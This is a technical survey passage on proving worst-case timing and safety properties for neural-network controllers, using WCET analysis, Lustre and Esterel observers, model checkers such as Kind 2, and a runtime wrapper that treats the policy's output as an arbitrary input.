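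Across seven programs, the resulting bounds exceeded the longest observed tick by about 13% on average, compared with 89% for an analysis that followed variables only in simple cases. In a program that controls a robot's sonar, the longest observed tick was 764 cycles, the new bound was 858, and the sum of the longest shares was 2,028. Following more variables also reduced the number of states to explore, because it ruled out impossible paths early.

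The benchmarks fitted entirely into on-chip memory, where every access takes one cycle. A small wrapper may well fit too, but a neural network's weights often do not.

### A network inside the tick

A plain feedforward network is well suited to timing analysis because it performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its loops have fixed lengths and it has few branches.

Roop, Pearce and Monadjem introduced *synchronous neural networks*, the Esterel-based approach mentioned earlier, in 2018. They obtained bounds of 0.82 ms for an exclusive-or network with 9 connections and 0.49 ms for an adder network with 15. Two years later, *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* presented Keras2C, a tool that does not use Esterel. It reads a trained network saved by the Keras toolkit and writes plain C code that runs only that network and needs no operating system. A compiler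 for Patmos translates the code, and an analysis tool called platin computes the bound, which was 0.1 ms for both small networks. The paper attributes the difference to overhead from compiling through Esterel, which suggests writing the wrapper in a synchronous language and the network in C.

The main test was a small racing car that steers by laser range readings around a track 20 m long and 10 m wide. Its controller must produce a command every 100 ms, during which the car travels 24 cm at its top speed of 2.4 m/s. The network has 24,320 connections. If the code uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers, the analysis bounds one evaluation at 82.83 ms on a single Patmos core at 50 MHz. That leaves about 17 ms for the rest of the tick.

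With floating-point arithmetic, the bound rises to 3,235 ms, more than 32 times the deadline. The bound may be far above the real execution time, because the timing of floating-point operations is hard to predict and this makes the analysis inaccurate. But the analysis no longer guarantees that the network will meet the deadline.

The fixed-point bound is about 170 cycles per connection. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 60,000 parameters, has a bound of 752 ms in fixed point and more than 30 seconds in floating point. At 170 cycles per connection, one pass through a network with 10 billion connections would take over nine hours on this processor.

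The paper also compared Keras2C with TensorFlow Lite, a widely used system for running networks on phones and small computers, by timing both on a Raspberry Pi. All times below are in milliseconds:

| Network | Connections | Proved bound (Patmos, fixed point) | Keras2C on the Pi: average / longest run | TensorFlow Lite on the Pi: average / longest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 9 | 0.1 | 0.0023 / 0.06 | 0.027 / 15.10 |
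| Adder | 15 | 0.1 | 0.0026 / 0.064 | 0.024 / 10.06 |
| Rabbit | 576 | 2.93 | 0.026 / 0.14 | 0.046 / 10.15 |
| Wolf | 840 | 4.03 | 0.037 / 0.13 | 0.048 / 13.07 |
| Racing car | 24,320 | 82.83 | 0.98 / 1.401 | 0.096 / 2.269 |

TensorFlow Lite ran the racing car's network ten times faster on average than the Keras2C code, but its longest run took 24 times its average, compared with 1.4 times for Keras2C. A controller with a hard deadline benefits more from consistent run times than from a low average.

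The paper also labels the longest run times "WCET", but these are only the largest values in a sample of one million runs with random inputs, and a later run could take longer. One million ticks of 100 ms are about 28 hours of driving, which a fleet of a thousand cars completes in under two minutes. The Patmos figures bound every run, provided the analysis tool's model of the processor is right.

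### What makes inference time vary

Static analysis fails on TensorFlow Lite because of the software around the network. TensorFlow Lite needs Linux, which can interrupt the program, and its runtime includes a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory at times the programmer doesn't choose. Its code is also written to run any network, so it contains many paths that a particular network never uses.

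Larger networks usually need a graphics processor (GPU), whose hardware also makes timing harder to guarantee. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni et al., 2025) lists three main difficulties for real-time use: a running task cannot be interrupted, execution times vary, and tasks compete for shared resources. If a car's policy shares a GPU with software that recognises road signs, either one can delay the other. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats timing and stable output as independent properties under such competition, so getting the usual outputs in a test does not show that they will arrive on time.

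Some safety measures add to the computing load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that proposes running several different networks and taking a vote on their outputs. The vote can protect against one network's mistake, but if it needs every network's output, the result isn't ready until the slowest network finishes.

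Some networks skip layers or multiplications by zero, so the amount of computation also depends on the camera image. According to *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025), an earlier study of networks for autonomous driving traced the variation in inference time to six sources: the data, I/O, the model, the runtime, the hardware and the perception system as a whole.

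The number of multiply-and-add operations in a network is a limited guide to its running time, as Lee, Choi and Park (2026) found in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices* when they ran ten image classifiers on an embedded device. A better estimate, the *roofline model*, also counts the data that the processor has to move. An operation that needs F calculations and B bytes takes at least max(F/π, B/β) seconds on hardware that can perform at most π calculations per second and move at most β bytes per second. As *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) explains, this is a lower bound, so it can prove that a network is too slow for a deadline but not that it is fast enough.

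Average speed can also hide long delays. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) tests models on simulated robots whose controller executes an action every 50 ms. A model may output several actions at once, and it keeps up if its computing time divided by the number of actions is below 50 ms. A model that takes 400 ms to produce ten actions passes, at 40 ms each, but the first action is based on an observation at least 400 ms old. Taxys treats throughput and the delay of each response as separate requirements.

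### Bounds for parallel hardware

One remedy is parallel hardware with predictable timing. Kirschner and colleagues designed MultiVic, a processor with several cores that each use only their own local memory. A separate management core copies data in and out on a schedule fixed at compile time, so the computing cores never compete for memory. The main memory chip still has variable access times, so the schedule must allow for the slowest access.

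This design assumes that the flow of data through the network does not depend on the input, which holds for ordinary convolutional networks. The evaluation did not yet include a bound for a whole network. Kirschner and colleagues multiplied two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on each version of the processor and found very little variation. The eight-core version needed a median of about 729 million cycles, or 7.3 seconds at 100 MHz. That is roughly one and a half multiplications per cycle, far faster than the Patmos bound of 170 cycles per connection, though it is a measured median rather than a proved bound.

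Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, derive a worst-case bound for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. A program runs on such a GPU as a series of *kernels*, functions that the GPU spreads over dozens of small processors. When several kernels are ready at once, the hardware decides their order by rules that users cannot see. To avoid depending on those rules, Zhang and colleagues divide the kernels into groups, run the groups one after another, and give each kernel in a group processors in proportion to its work.

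For example, suppose that two kernels would take 120 ms and 40 ms on one processor, and the GPU has 80 processors. The first kernel gets 60 and the second gets 20, so both finish after 2 ms. The sum of the groups' times bounds the time of the whole computation. Compared with existing methods, this method reduced the worst-case bound by up to 32.8% and the measured time by up to 21.3%.

The bound covers a single periodic task, so a second program on the same GPU would invalidate it. It also assumes that each kernel's maximum time on one processor is known, and that this time falls in exact proportion as processors are added, down to a limit set by memory speed. An engineer still has to justify those assumptions for the GPU in the car.

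Other work predicts or measures timing without proving an upper limit. *DARIS* (2025) schedules several networks on one GPU and predicts each one's running time from its longest recent run, which suits systems that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. It notes that an earlier system, Clockwork, made times predictable by running one network at a time, which reduced throughput. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) keeps the whole inference loop on the GPU to reduce variation. It measures success by *jitter*, the difference between the longest and shortest observed response times. Lower jitter makes a missed deadline less likely, but future responses could still take longer than any observed so far.

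### Models that generate text

A language model's running time also varies with the length of its answer, which is unknown until the model finishes. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty in the input makes answers longer and therefore slower, according to *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025).

*TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025) estimates a language model's total response time. Processing a prompt of N tokens takes about aN² + bN + c. Generating each token of the answer then takes about pL + q, where L is the number of earlier tokens kept in memory. Fan and colleagues fitted the five constants to measurements on one GPU, with average errors of 1.22% for processing the prompt and 1.69% for generating a token. A smaller model predicts the answer's length, and they multiply that prediction by five as a safety margin, up to a fixed maximum.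 If the estimated total exceeds the time budget, the system discards part of the stored prompt to speed up the remaining steps.

Fan and colleagues call the cautious estimate a WCET. It stayed above the actual time in a test with answers of at most 64 tokens, but it isn't a WCET in the sense used for Patmos. The constants describe typical measurements, and nothing prevents an answer from being more than five times as long as predicted. An engineer could solve the length problem by always assuming the maximum length, but the constants would still describe typical measurements. The experiments also used budgets of 5 to 10 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in five seconds.

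When several users share a model, requests also have to wait for one another. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, gives a bound for high-priority requests. Suppose that the server admits at most B of them per time window, processes C requests at once, and never takes longer than s on any request. A new high-priority request may have to wait up to s for a running request to finish. The high-priority requests then run in ⌈B/C⌉ rounds (B/C rounded up), each lasting at most s, so the total is at most

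s · (1 + ⌈B/C⌉).

With B = C = 4 and s = 660 ms, this gives 1,320 ms, or 13 ticks of the car's wrapper.

The bound also requires that the server keep up with its high-priority load and that unfinished requests not accumulate from one window to the next. The assumption most likely to fail is the value of s. The longest processing time over 40 runs was 601 ms, but Tsai says that 660 ms is not a proven worst-case execution time. Because the server processes requests in batches, adding low-priority traffic slowed high-priority requests from 386 to 460 ms.

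Chronos, by Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi (2026), goes further in theory. Tsai describes it as a *schedulability analysis*, a proof that a set of tasks will meet its deadlines. It admits a request only if every token will provably arrive on time, assuming the longest possible answer and a worst-case model of step times. Its evaluation used a simulated GPU, but Tsai adapted the test to a real server with two GPUs. With a setting strict enough to be safe, the adapted version rejected every request with a deadline of 1,200 ms or less. It would therefore reject every request from a driving policy that had to answer within a 100 ms tick.

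## Proving safety properties with observers and a model checker

A wrapper that always finishes its ticks on time can still send the wrong command. To rule that out, engineers write the requirement as an observer and use a model checker to search for any run in which the observer raises its alarm. *Synchronous Observers and the Verification of Reactive Systems* (Halbwachs, Lagnier and Raymond, 1994) introduced the technique. The observer is written in the same language as the program, so engineers can read it and run it on examples to check whether it expresses the requirement they intended.

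### Writing a requirement as an observer

Suppose that once an obstacle appears, the wrapper must brake before a deadline event arrives, for example from a timer. Halbwachs and Raymond, in *Validation of Synchronous Reactive Systems*, give an observer for this pattern in Lustre, shown here with names changed to suit the car:

```
node BrakesInTime(obstacle, brake, deadline: bool) returns (ok: bool);
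var wait: bool;
let
  wait = if brake then false
         else if obstacle then true
         else (false -> pre wait);
  ok = not (deadline and wait);
tel
```

The variable `wait` is true from the tick in which the obstacle appears until the wrapper brakes. If the deadline arrives while `wait` is true, `ok` is false, which signals an alarm. Suppose the obstacle appears in tick 3 and the wrapper brakes in tick 5. A deadline in tick 6 leaves `ok` true throughout, but a deadline in tick 4 makes it false in that tick.

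A wrapper that needs a tick or two before it brakes can't meet this requirement if deadlines may arrive at any time. The engineer therefore writes another observer for the environment, whose output `realistic` stays true as long as the inputs behave as expected. Halbwachs and Raymond assume that a deadline never comes earlier than two ticks after the danger:

```
realistic = not deadline or
  (true -> pre (not obstacle and (true -> pre (not obstacle))));
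```

The wrapper and both observers run in parallel as one larger program. The model checker has to show that for every sequence of inputs, either `ok` is always true or `realistic` is false at some point. Nothing else restricts the inputs, so the policy's proposal can take any value in any tick.

Assumptions are easy to get slightly wrong. The equation above excludes a deadline one or two ticks after the obstacle appears but allows one in the same tick. A wrapper that brakes one tick after detecting the obstacle would therefore fail in that case, which the model checker would return as a counterexample.

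What happens after an assumption fails also matters. Rushby (2014), in *The Versatile Synchronous Observer*, considers a run in which the assumption fails in step 4 and holds again in step 5, where the property fails. A rule that compares the assumption and the property one step at a time counts step 5 as a violation, although the bad input in step 4 may have caused it. Rushby therefore keeps the assumption's flag false once it has become false. Lesar, the model checker that Halbwachs and Raymond describe, avoids the problem by exploring only states that the program can reach without breaking an assumption.

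Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because they make every property provable. If the car is assumed to be always faster than 25 m/s and also always slower than 20 m/s, no run satisfies both assumptions, so the proof covers no runs. Rushby checks for this by asking the model checker to prove that the assumptions are already false in the second step. This proof should fail, and a counterexample shows that at least one run still satisfies the assumptions in that step.

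### Searching for a reachable alarm

The state of the combined program consists of the values it stores between ticks. If these are all true-or-false values, the number of states is finite and the checker can visit every reachable one. The checker starts from the initial state, tries every combination of inputs, and repeats this from each new state it finds. If it reaches an alarm, the inputs that led there form the counterexample. If it runs out of new states without reaching an alarm, it has proved the property.

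An *explicit-state* checker handles one state at a time, while a *symbolic* checker handles sets of states, each set described by a logical formula. In a program with 40 Boolean variables, the formula `wait` describes 2³⁹ states, or about 550 billion. Lesar can work either way. It also ignores any parts of the program that can't affect the property. These parts are easy to identify in Lustre because the equations show every dependency.

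Distances and speeds are numbers, so the car's wrapper has far too many states to list. Newer tools use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a formula containing both logic and arithmetic. Champion, Mebsout and colleagues (2016), in *The Kind 2 Model Checker*, describe a tool that combines several methods of this type for Lustre. The simplest is *k-induction*, which proves a property P in two parts:

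- P holds in the first k ticks of every run.
- Whenever P holds in k consecutive ticks, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. The solver never lists the reachable states, but the inductive step also covers states the program can't reach, and these can make the proof of a true property fail.

*Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types (Extended)* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) describes a tank that must hold between 1 and 19 litres. The tank drains at 0.1 litres per second, and an open valve adds 0.5 litres per second. Every tenth of a second, a controller checks the level, opening the valve at 1.5 litres or below and closing it at 18.5 or above. The tank never overflows, but ordinary induction can't show this, because a tank at exactly 19 litres with an open valve satisfies the requirement and yet contains 19.04 litres at the next check.

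The usual remedy is to prove a stronger property. Chen and colleagues add the condition that the level is at most 18.96 litres whenever the valve is open, and at least 1.01 litres whenever it is closed. The stronger property is inductive and implies the original. A larger k also works here. If the valve is open now, the level one tick ago was below 18.5 litres, so it is now below 18.54. Induction with k = 2 therefore rules out an open valve at 19 litres.

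The car's requirement d > 0 has the same problem. It holds when the car is 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but no command can keep it true for another tick. A proof needs an invariant that links the remaining distance to the speed.

Kind 2 can search for such invariants automatically. One of its methods, IC3, strengthens the property step by step until it becomes inductive. By default, Kind 2 runs IC3, k-induction, several invariant generators and a plain search for counterexamples in parallel. Running both IC3 and k-induction helps because IC3 can prove some properties that aren't k-inductive for any k, and k-induction can prove some that are hard to prove with IC3.

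Users also have to trust the model checker, which is a complicated program. Kind 2 can therefore produce a certificate, consisting of an invariant and a value of k, that an ordinary SMT solver can check independently. In early tests, producing and checking certificates increased the running time by less than a factor of ten. *The JKind Model Checker* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar tool that traces each proved property to the parts of the model its proof depends on.

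### A railway crossing in Esterel

In *A Solution to the Generalized Railroad Crossing Problem in ESTEREL*, Puchol verified a controller for a gate where several railway tracks cross a road. Sensors report when a train enters or leaves a larger region around the crossing. The gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, but must not stay down forever.

Puchol modelled the trains and the gate in Esterel too, and ran them in parallel with the controller. A train can approach on any of three tracks at any tick, if that track is free. Each train spends 6 ticks in the region before the crossing and 4 ticks in the crossing itself. The gate takes 4 ticks to go up or down. In each tick, the controller emits `LOWER` if the signal `IN_R` or `IN_I` is present, and `RAISE` otherwise.

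`IN_R` means that a train is in the region approaching the crossing, and `IN_I` means that a train is in the crossing. The controller orders the gate down in the same tick that a train enters the region, so the gate is down two ticks before the train arrives.

Puchol proved two properties:

- **Safety:** whenever `IN_I` is present, the gate is down.
- **Utility:** if no train has been in the region or the crossing for 5 ticks, the gate is up.

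A gate that never opens satisfies the first property but not the second. An observer can check the utility property, even though it sounds like a liveness property, because its 5-tick limit means that a finite trace can show a violation.

A translator turned both properties from temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, into Esterel observers that emit a signal when a property fails. The Esterel version 3 compiler then combined the observers with the rest of the program into a single automaton. Because this compiler generates every reachable state, checking the properties only required searching the automaton for a state that emits a violation signal.

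Compiled separately, the controller has 4 states, the gate 11 and each of the three trains 12, which gives 76,032 combinations. Only 1,468 are reachable. Adding the observers did not increase this number, because an observer whose property always holds has no new information to store. On a workstation with 32 MB of memory, compiling everything took about 14 seconds and each search took about 11.

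The tools found a subtle scenario that violated one of the properties, and this led Puchol to a program error he thought would otherwise have been very hard to find. The final proof covers every pattern of arrivals on three tracks, but only for trains with exactly the modelled timing. Puchol argues that more flexible timing would not add worse cases. That is plausible for slower trains, but a train that reached the crossing in 3 ticks would get there before the gate was down. The proof doesn't extend to a fourth track either, because the number of trains is fixed when the program is compiled.

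### Compiling time limits into Lustre

Many requirements for vehicles contain time limits, such as "if the gap becomes unsafe, it must recover within four ticks". Engineers often write such requirements in Signal Temporal Logic (STL). In its tick-based version, □[a,b] φ means that φ holds in every tick from a to b ticks from now, and ◇[a,b] φ means that φ holds in at least one of those ticks. Kenwright and colleagues compile these formulas into Lustre observers.

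STL formulas refer to future inputs, which a running observer hasn't received yet, so its verdict can be *true*, *false* or *unknown*. For □[0,5] φ, a single tick without φ makes the verdict *false*. If φ keeps holding, the verdict stays *unknown* until the last tick of the window, when it becomes *true*. A *true* or *false* verdict never changes.

Nested formulas are harder to follow, so the compiler unrolls them. Take □[2,4] ◇[3,5] φ, evaluated from tick 0. The outer operator has three starting points, and the compiler creates one small observer for each:

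| Starting tick | φ must hold at least once in |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | ticks 5 to 7 |
| 3 | ticks 6 to 8 |
| 4 | ticks 7 to 9 |

The whole formula is true once all three observers output true, and false as soon as one outputs false. In one case study, φ is true when a mass on a spring is within 0.05 of its target position. φ first becomes true in tick 7, which lies in all three windows, so the verdict becomes true in that tick, two ticks before the last window closes. If φ had still been false in tick 7, the verdict would have become false, because the first window closes in that tick.

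Engineers usually want a requirement to hold for as long as the system runs, so Kenwright and colleagues allow an outermost "always" without a time limit. The observer keeps a fixed number of copies of the inner formula, one for each recent starting tick, and reuses the oldest copy once that copy has finished. At run time, such a formula can only become false or stay unknown. In their second case study, a car follows another that makes an emergency stop, and one formula requires the gap to keep returning to at least 10 m for two consecutive ticks. The gap drops below 10 m in tick 11, and the observer reports the violation in tick 14.

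Kenwright and colleagues tested eight properties, four for each case study, and the running observers and Kind 2 agreed on all of them. This agreement is a useful check on the compiler but a fairly easy test for the model checker, because both case studies include the physical system in the Lustre program and take no outside inputs. Each program therefore has only one possible run, whereas a wrapper that receives proposals from a policy has an enormous number.

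On a 2020 laptop, the observers took between 6.7 and 206.5 nanoseconds per tick. The slowest would use about two millionths of the car's 100 ms tick. These times are the fastest of five long runs, so they are not worst-case bounds, but the observers do the same amount of work in every tick.

Long windows can make an observer much larger. The number of small observers is the product of the widths of all the windows except the innermost. At the car's tick rate, a ten-second window covers 101 ticks, so two such windows nested around a third operator would need 10,201 small observers. Many of these observers overlap, and Kenwright and colleagues suggest sharing work between them as a future improvement.

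### Contracts between components

Model checking gets harder as programs grow, partly because each added component can multiply the number of possible states (*state explosion*). In the railway example, a fourth train would multiply the number of combinations by 12.

One remedy is to give each component a *contract*, which consists of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, a filter in the car might guarantee that the distance it reports never exceeds the raw sensor reading. The model checker first proves that the filter satisfies this contract, then uses the contract in place of the filter's implementation when it checks the braking logic. It also has to prove that the rest of the program always satisfies the filter's assumptions.

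Champion and colleagues tried this on part of a flight control model for a medium-sized aircraft. Kind 2 verified every component in about 400 seconds with contracts, but without them it ran for two hours on the top level and reached no conclusion. The solvers could not handle the model's non-linear formulas, so Champion and colleagues had to replace them with simpler contracts.

AGREE applies the same idea to the architecture of a whole system. Engineers describe the components and their connections in AADL, a modelling language for embedded systems, and attach a contract to each component. AGREE translates the model into Lustre and calls a model checker, which proves layer by layer that the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) explains that AGREE assumes the lowest-level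 components satisfy their contracts, so someone has to establish that separately.

Liu and colleagues automated part of this step by exporting the contracts as observers for Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control software. They tested it on an aircraft's brake computer, in which one unit calculates the braking pressure and another checks it. The observers revealed two mismatches between the Simulink design and its contracts, one of them in the first step. An earlier manual review had missed both.

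*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) uses AGREE to prove properties of an aircraft with a human pilot and an autonomous copilot. The copilot warns the pilot about unreliable position sensors and suggests a replacement, but the pilot decides whether to switch. One property is that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. The proof assumes that the copilot and the pilot both satisfy their contracts, including one that requires the pilot to respond to every warning.

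The copilot consisted of explicit rules, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues could translate it into the language of another model checker, nuXmv, and test it against its requirements. They found that the copilot did not check whether the new sensor was reliable before suggesting a switch, although its contract required it to. A neural policy has no such rules to translate, so a contract stating that its proposals are sensible would remain an assumption. The wrapper's proof is much stronger if it doesn't rely on that assumption.

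Contracts can also contradict themselves. Suppose one guarantee requires full braking whenever an obstacle is within 30 m, and another forbids hard braking on ice. No program can satisfy both when an obstacle is within 30 m on an icy road. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) describes a tool that checks for such conflicts before anyone writes the component. In earlier case studies, engineers had to revise the requirements completely after contracts turned out to be impossible for any program to satisfy.

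Even with contracts, proofs can take a long time. In *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns Using Observers* (2016), AGREE translated a vehicle model into about 1,000 lines of Lustre, and JKind took about eight hours to prove three properties. JKind can save the intermediate facts, or invariants, it discovers during a proof. When the researchers supplied these in a second run, it proved all three properties in under ten seconds. Most of the eight hours evidently went into finding the right invariants, so an engineer who makes a small change to the wrapper may not have to wait that long again.

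### False alarms from ignoring data

Some model checkers avoid large numbers of states by ignoring numerical values. XEVE, a verification tool for Esterel, works on circuits with only Boolean signals, so for a program that contains numbers, the compiler can leave them out and keep only the control structure. *Behavior-Preserving Abstraction of ESTEREL Programs*, by Koblenc and Tyszberowicz, gives a small example of how this can cause a false alarm. The program sets a variable v to 1 and emits `Error` only if v differs from 1, so it never emits `Error`. XEVE reports that it might, because without the value of v either branch looks possible.

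Lesar originally had the same weakness. Halbwachs and Raymond describe a subway train that should pass one beacon per second. The program marks the train as early when it is more than 10 beacons ahead of schedule, and as late when it is more than 10 behind. A checker that ignores the numbers reports that a train can be early and late at once. An extension to Lesar removes this false alarm by detecting that no number is both greater than 10 and less than −10.

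Ignoring the data adds behaviours and never removes any, so a successful proof still applies to the real program. But the model checker may also report a violation that the real program can't produce, and an engineer could waste time fixing a correct program.

Koblenc and Tyszberowicz replace each number with signals for the ranges that matter. In their example, a controller sets a motor's force to 3 × (100 − speed) and turns on the cooling when the force is above 270 or below −270. The force exceeds 270 exactly when the speed is below 10, so a Boolean signal for "speed below 10" is enough to test that condition. Their tool finds such ranges automatically and rewrites the program without numbers, and XEVE can then check it without false alarms.

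The method relies on each value depending on one other value through a formula such as ax + b, with constants a and b. The car's distance doesn't fit this pattern because each update combines the previous distance, the speed and the acceleration, so an SMT-based tool such as Kind 2 is a better choice for proving d > 0.

### Checking the compiled monitor

Engineers can also leave an observer running in the car as a monitor, but they then need to know that the compiled monitor does what its source code specifies. A verified compiler such as Vélus provides that assurance for every Lustre program it compiles. Engineers can instead check each compiled program individually, which takes less work.

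*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* presents CopilotVerifier, a tool of this type for the Copilot language. NASA uses Copilot to write monitors for experimental aircraft. The language was originally based on Lustre and compiles to C. For each monitor, CopilotVerifier proves that the C code calls the same alarm functions as the specification, with the same arguments and in the same ticks.

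The proof is a *bisimulation*, which shows that two systems stay in matching states as they run. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turning the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. The specification describes an endless stream of temperatures, while the C program stores five of them in an array and overwrites the oldest at each tick. CopilotVerifier first proves that the five initial values match. It then assumes that the two systems match at an arbitrary tick, and proves that they call the same functions and still match one tick later. For the thermostat, the second step consists of 44 small proofs, 30 of which show that the program never reads or writes outside the array. An SMT solver does them all automatically.

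CopilotVerifier found errors in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe memory accesses and a sign function that returned 1 for an input of zero in the C code but 0 in the specification. The developers fixed these errors, and NASA's Langley Research Center has since flown drones with monitors that the tool had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

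The project took just under a year, partly because the developers accepted some gaps in the proof. The tool compares the specification with an intermediate form of the program that the Clang compiler produces at its lowest optimisation setting. If engineers use a higher setting for the final program, they have to trust that Clang optimises it correctly. For decimal arithmetic, the tool normally checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, and doesn't analyse the results.

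The engineers write the alarm functions, so the proof doesn't cover them. In the car, such a function might apply the brakes when the monitor detects a violation. CopilotVerifier proves that the monitor calls this function at the right time, but assumes that the function doesn't crash or overwrite the monitor's memory. It also doesn't check whether the specification is right. If an engineer writes 1 m instead of 10 m as the minimum distance, the compiled monitor will enforce the wrong limit.

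## Treating the policy as an arbitrary input

A model checker tries every possible sequence of inputs to a Lustre program, and the policy's proposal can be one of those inputs. If the checker proves that the car never reaches the obstacle, the proof holds whatever the policy proposes, and nobody has to analyse the network.

### The argument

Let U be the set of proposals that the policy may output, here all accelerations from −8 to +2 m/s². Let x be the combined state of the wrapper and the plant: the distance, the speed and whatever the wrapper stores between ticks. The next state is F(x, u, w), where u is the proposal and w stands for influences outside anyone's control, such as wind. To prove a safety property, it is enough to find a set of states I with the following features:

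- The initial state is in I.
- Every state in I satisfies the property.
- If x is in I, then F(x, u, w) is also in I, for every u in U and every w that the assumptions allow.

By induction, every state of every run is in I. A real policy outputs some member of U at each tick, so its runs stay in I too.

The policy's weights, memory and random numbers do not appear in F, so the result holds even for a policy that picks accelerations at random, and it holds in every run, not just with high probability. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. An attacker who chooses the proposals can't make the property fail, even with the wrapper's source code and the ability to predict every gust of wind, because the proof allows for the worst combination of u and w.

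In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, the two-part safety proof for a system with a network N has this form:

ψ(N), and for every f, ψ(f) implies that the system with f in place of N is safe.

Here ψ is a specification of the network. Proof by arbitrary input is the extreme case where ψ requires only that the outputs belong to U. A range check at run time can then enforce ψ, so the first part needs no network verifier.

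### Conditions on the real system

The argument applies to a real car only if the policy's output is in U. Model checkers usually treat Lustre's `real` as the real numbers, but floating-point formats also contain infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0. The comparisons <, >, <= and >= are all false when either side is NaN. A check that rejects `a` if `a < -8.0 or a > 2.0` therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts `a` only if `a >= -8.0 and a <= 2.0` stops it. The two checks are equivalent for real numbers, so a proof over the reals can't reveal the difference.

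Forcing the value into range with C's standard functions can make a broken network produce full acceleration. `fmin` ignores a NaN argument and returns the other one, so `fmax(-8.0, fmin(2.0, a))` returns +2 when `a` is NaN. The safety proof still applies, since +2 is in U.

The wrapper also needs an input in every tick, even if the network has not finished. Proposals that are left over from an earlier tick, duplicated or reordered do not invalidate the proof, because they still belong to U. But if the wrapper stops and waits for the network, the proof is no longer valid, because no tick takes place in the meantime and the brakes receive no new command. Engineers can avoid this by adding a "no answer" value to U, which the model checker then tries in every tick. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly recommends that learned components explicitly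 report unknown or degraded outputs.

Every route from the policy to the plant must pass through the wrapper. Lustre's equations show all the dependencies inside the program but none outside it. If the computer running the policy shares a data bus with the brakes, it might be able to command them directly. If it shares memory with the wrapper, a bug could overwrite the wrapper's stored values. Engineers have to rule out such routes with separate hardware or an operating system that enforces isolation.

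The policy can also bypass the wrapper in a less obvious way, through the wrapper's inputs. If the same network also estimates the distance from camera images, the proof must let that estimate take any value, because it is an output of the policy too. The wrapper then cannot reliably tell when the car should brake.

Finally, the wrapper needs enough control over the plant. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs v²/16 metres to stop, or 25 m at 20 m/s. If it starts 24 m from the obstacle at that speed, no wrapper can prevent the collision. On an icy road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m, and a proof that assumes 8 m/s² does not apply.

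### A wrapper that only observes

Suppose the car starts 100 m from the obstacle and the wrapper passes on every proposal unchanged. The whole system fits into a few lines of Lustre:

```
node Car(a: real) returns (realistic, ok: bool);
var d, v: real;
let
  v = 20.0 -> pre v + 0.1 * pre a;
  d = 100.0 -> pre d - 0.1 * pre v - 0.005 * pre a;
  realistic = a >= -8.0 and a <= 2.0;
  ok = d > 0.0;
tel
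```

The policy appears only as the input `a`. (The code leaves out the rule that a braking car stops at speed zero, which makes no difference in the run below.)

The model checker can't prove `ok` and returns a counterexample, such as a policy that proposes +2 in every tick. After n ticks, the distance is 100 − 2n − 0.01n² metres. This is 1.19 m after 41 ticks and negative after 42, so the car hits the obstacle, at about 28 m/s.

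The counterexample shows that the wrapper does nothing to prevent this kind of driving, even if no trained policy would drive this way. The car's safety therefore depends entirely on the network.

Adding a warning doesn't change that. Suppose the wrapper raises an alarm once the remaining distance is at most the stopping distance, v²/16. With the policy that always accelerates, the alarm comes in tick 27, when the car is 38.7 m from the obstacle and needs 40.3 m to stop. Engineers can prove that no collision happens without an alarm, whatever the policy does. But d > 0 still fails, because the alarm isn't connected to the brakes. Even if it were, it would come one tick too late. To prove d > 0, the wrapper must be able to replace the policy's command, and in this run it must do so by tick 26.

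### What is lost

A proof that covers every policy can't show that the car eventually arrives, because a policy that proposes −8 in every tick stops the car after 25 m and keeps it there. The wrapper could move the car forward whenever it has stood still for too long, but the wrapper would then be driving instead of the policy.

The proof does not show how well the policy drives. An untrained network gets the same guarantee as an excellent one, although the wrapper may have to overrule the untrained network constantly. Engineers have to measure comfort, energy use and the number of interventions separately.

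End-to-end determinism is lost as well. The wrapper keeps only *conditional determinism*, which means it is guaranteed to repeat its commands only if it receives the same readings and proposals in the same ticks. This is enough for engineers to replay a drive exactly, even if the policy is random or no longer exists. They need a log with the wrapper's initial state and, for each tick, the sensor readings and either the proposal or "no answer". The log has to preserve every bit of these values. If the wrapper rejects accelerations above 0, and the log rounds a proposal of 0.004 to 0.00, the replay will accept a proposal that the car rejected. At eight bytes each and ten ticks per second, the proposals from an hour of driving take up 288 kilobytes. The log does not need the camera images unless the wrapper itself reads them.

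A replay can show why the wrapper braked, but not why the network proposed to accelerate. It is also less informative if engineers change the wrapper. If a new version had braked one tick earlier, the car would have been in a different place from then on, so the network would have received different images and might have made different proposals. The recorded proposals are still a valid test of the new wrapper's safety, because they belong to U, but they no longer predict how the drive would have gone.

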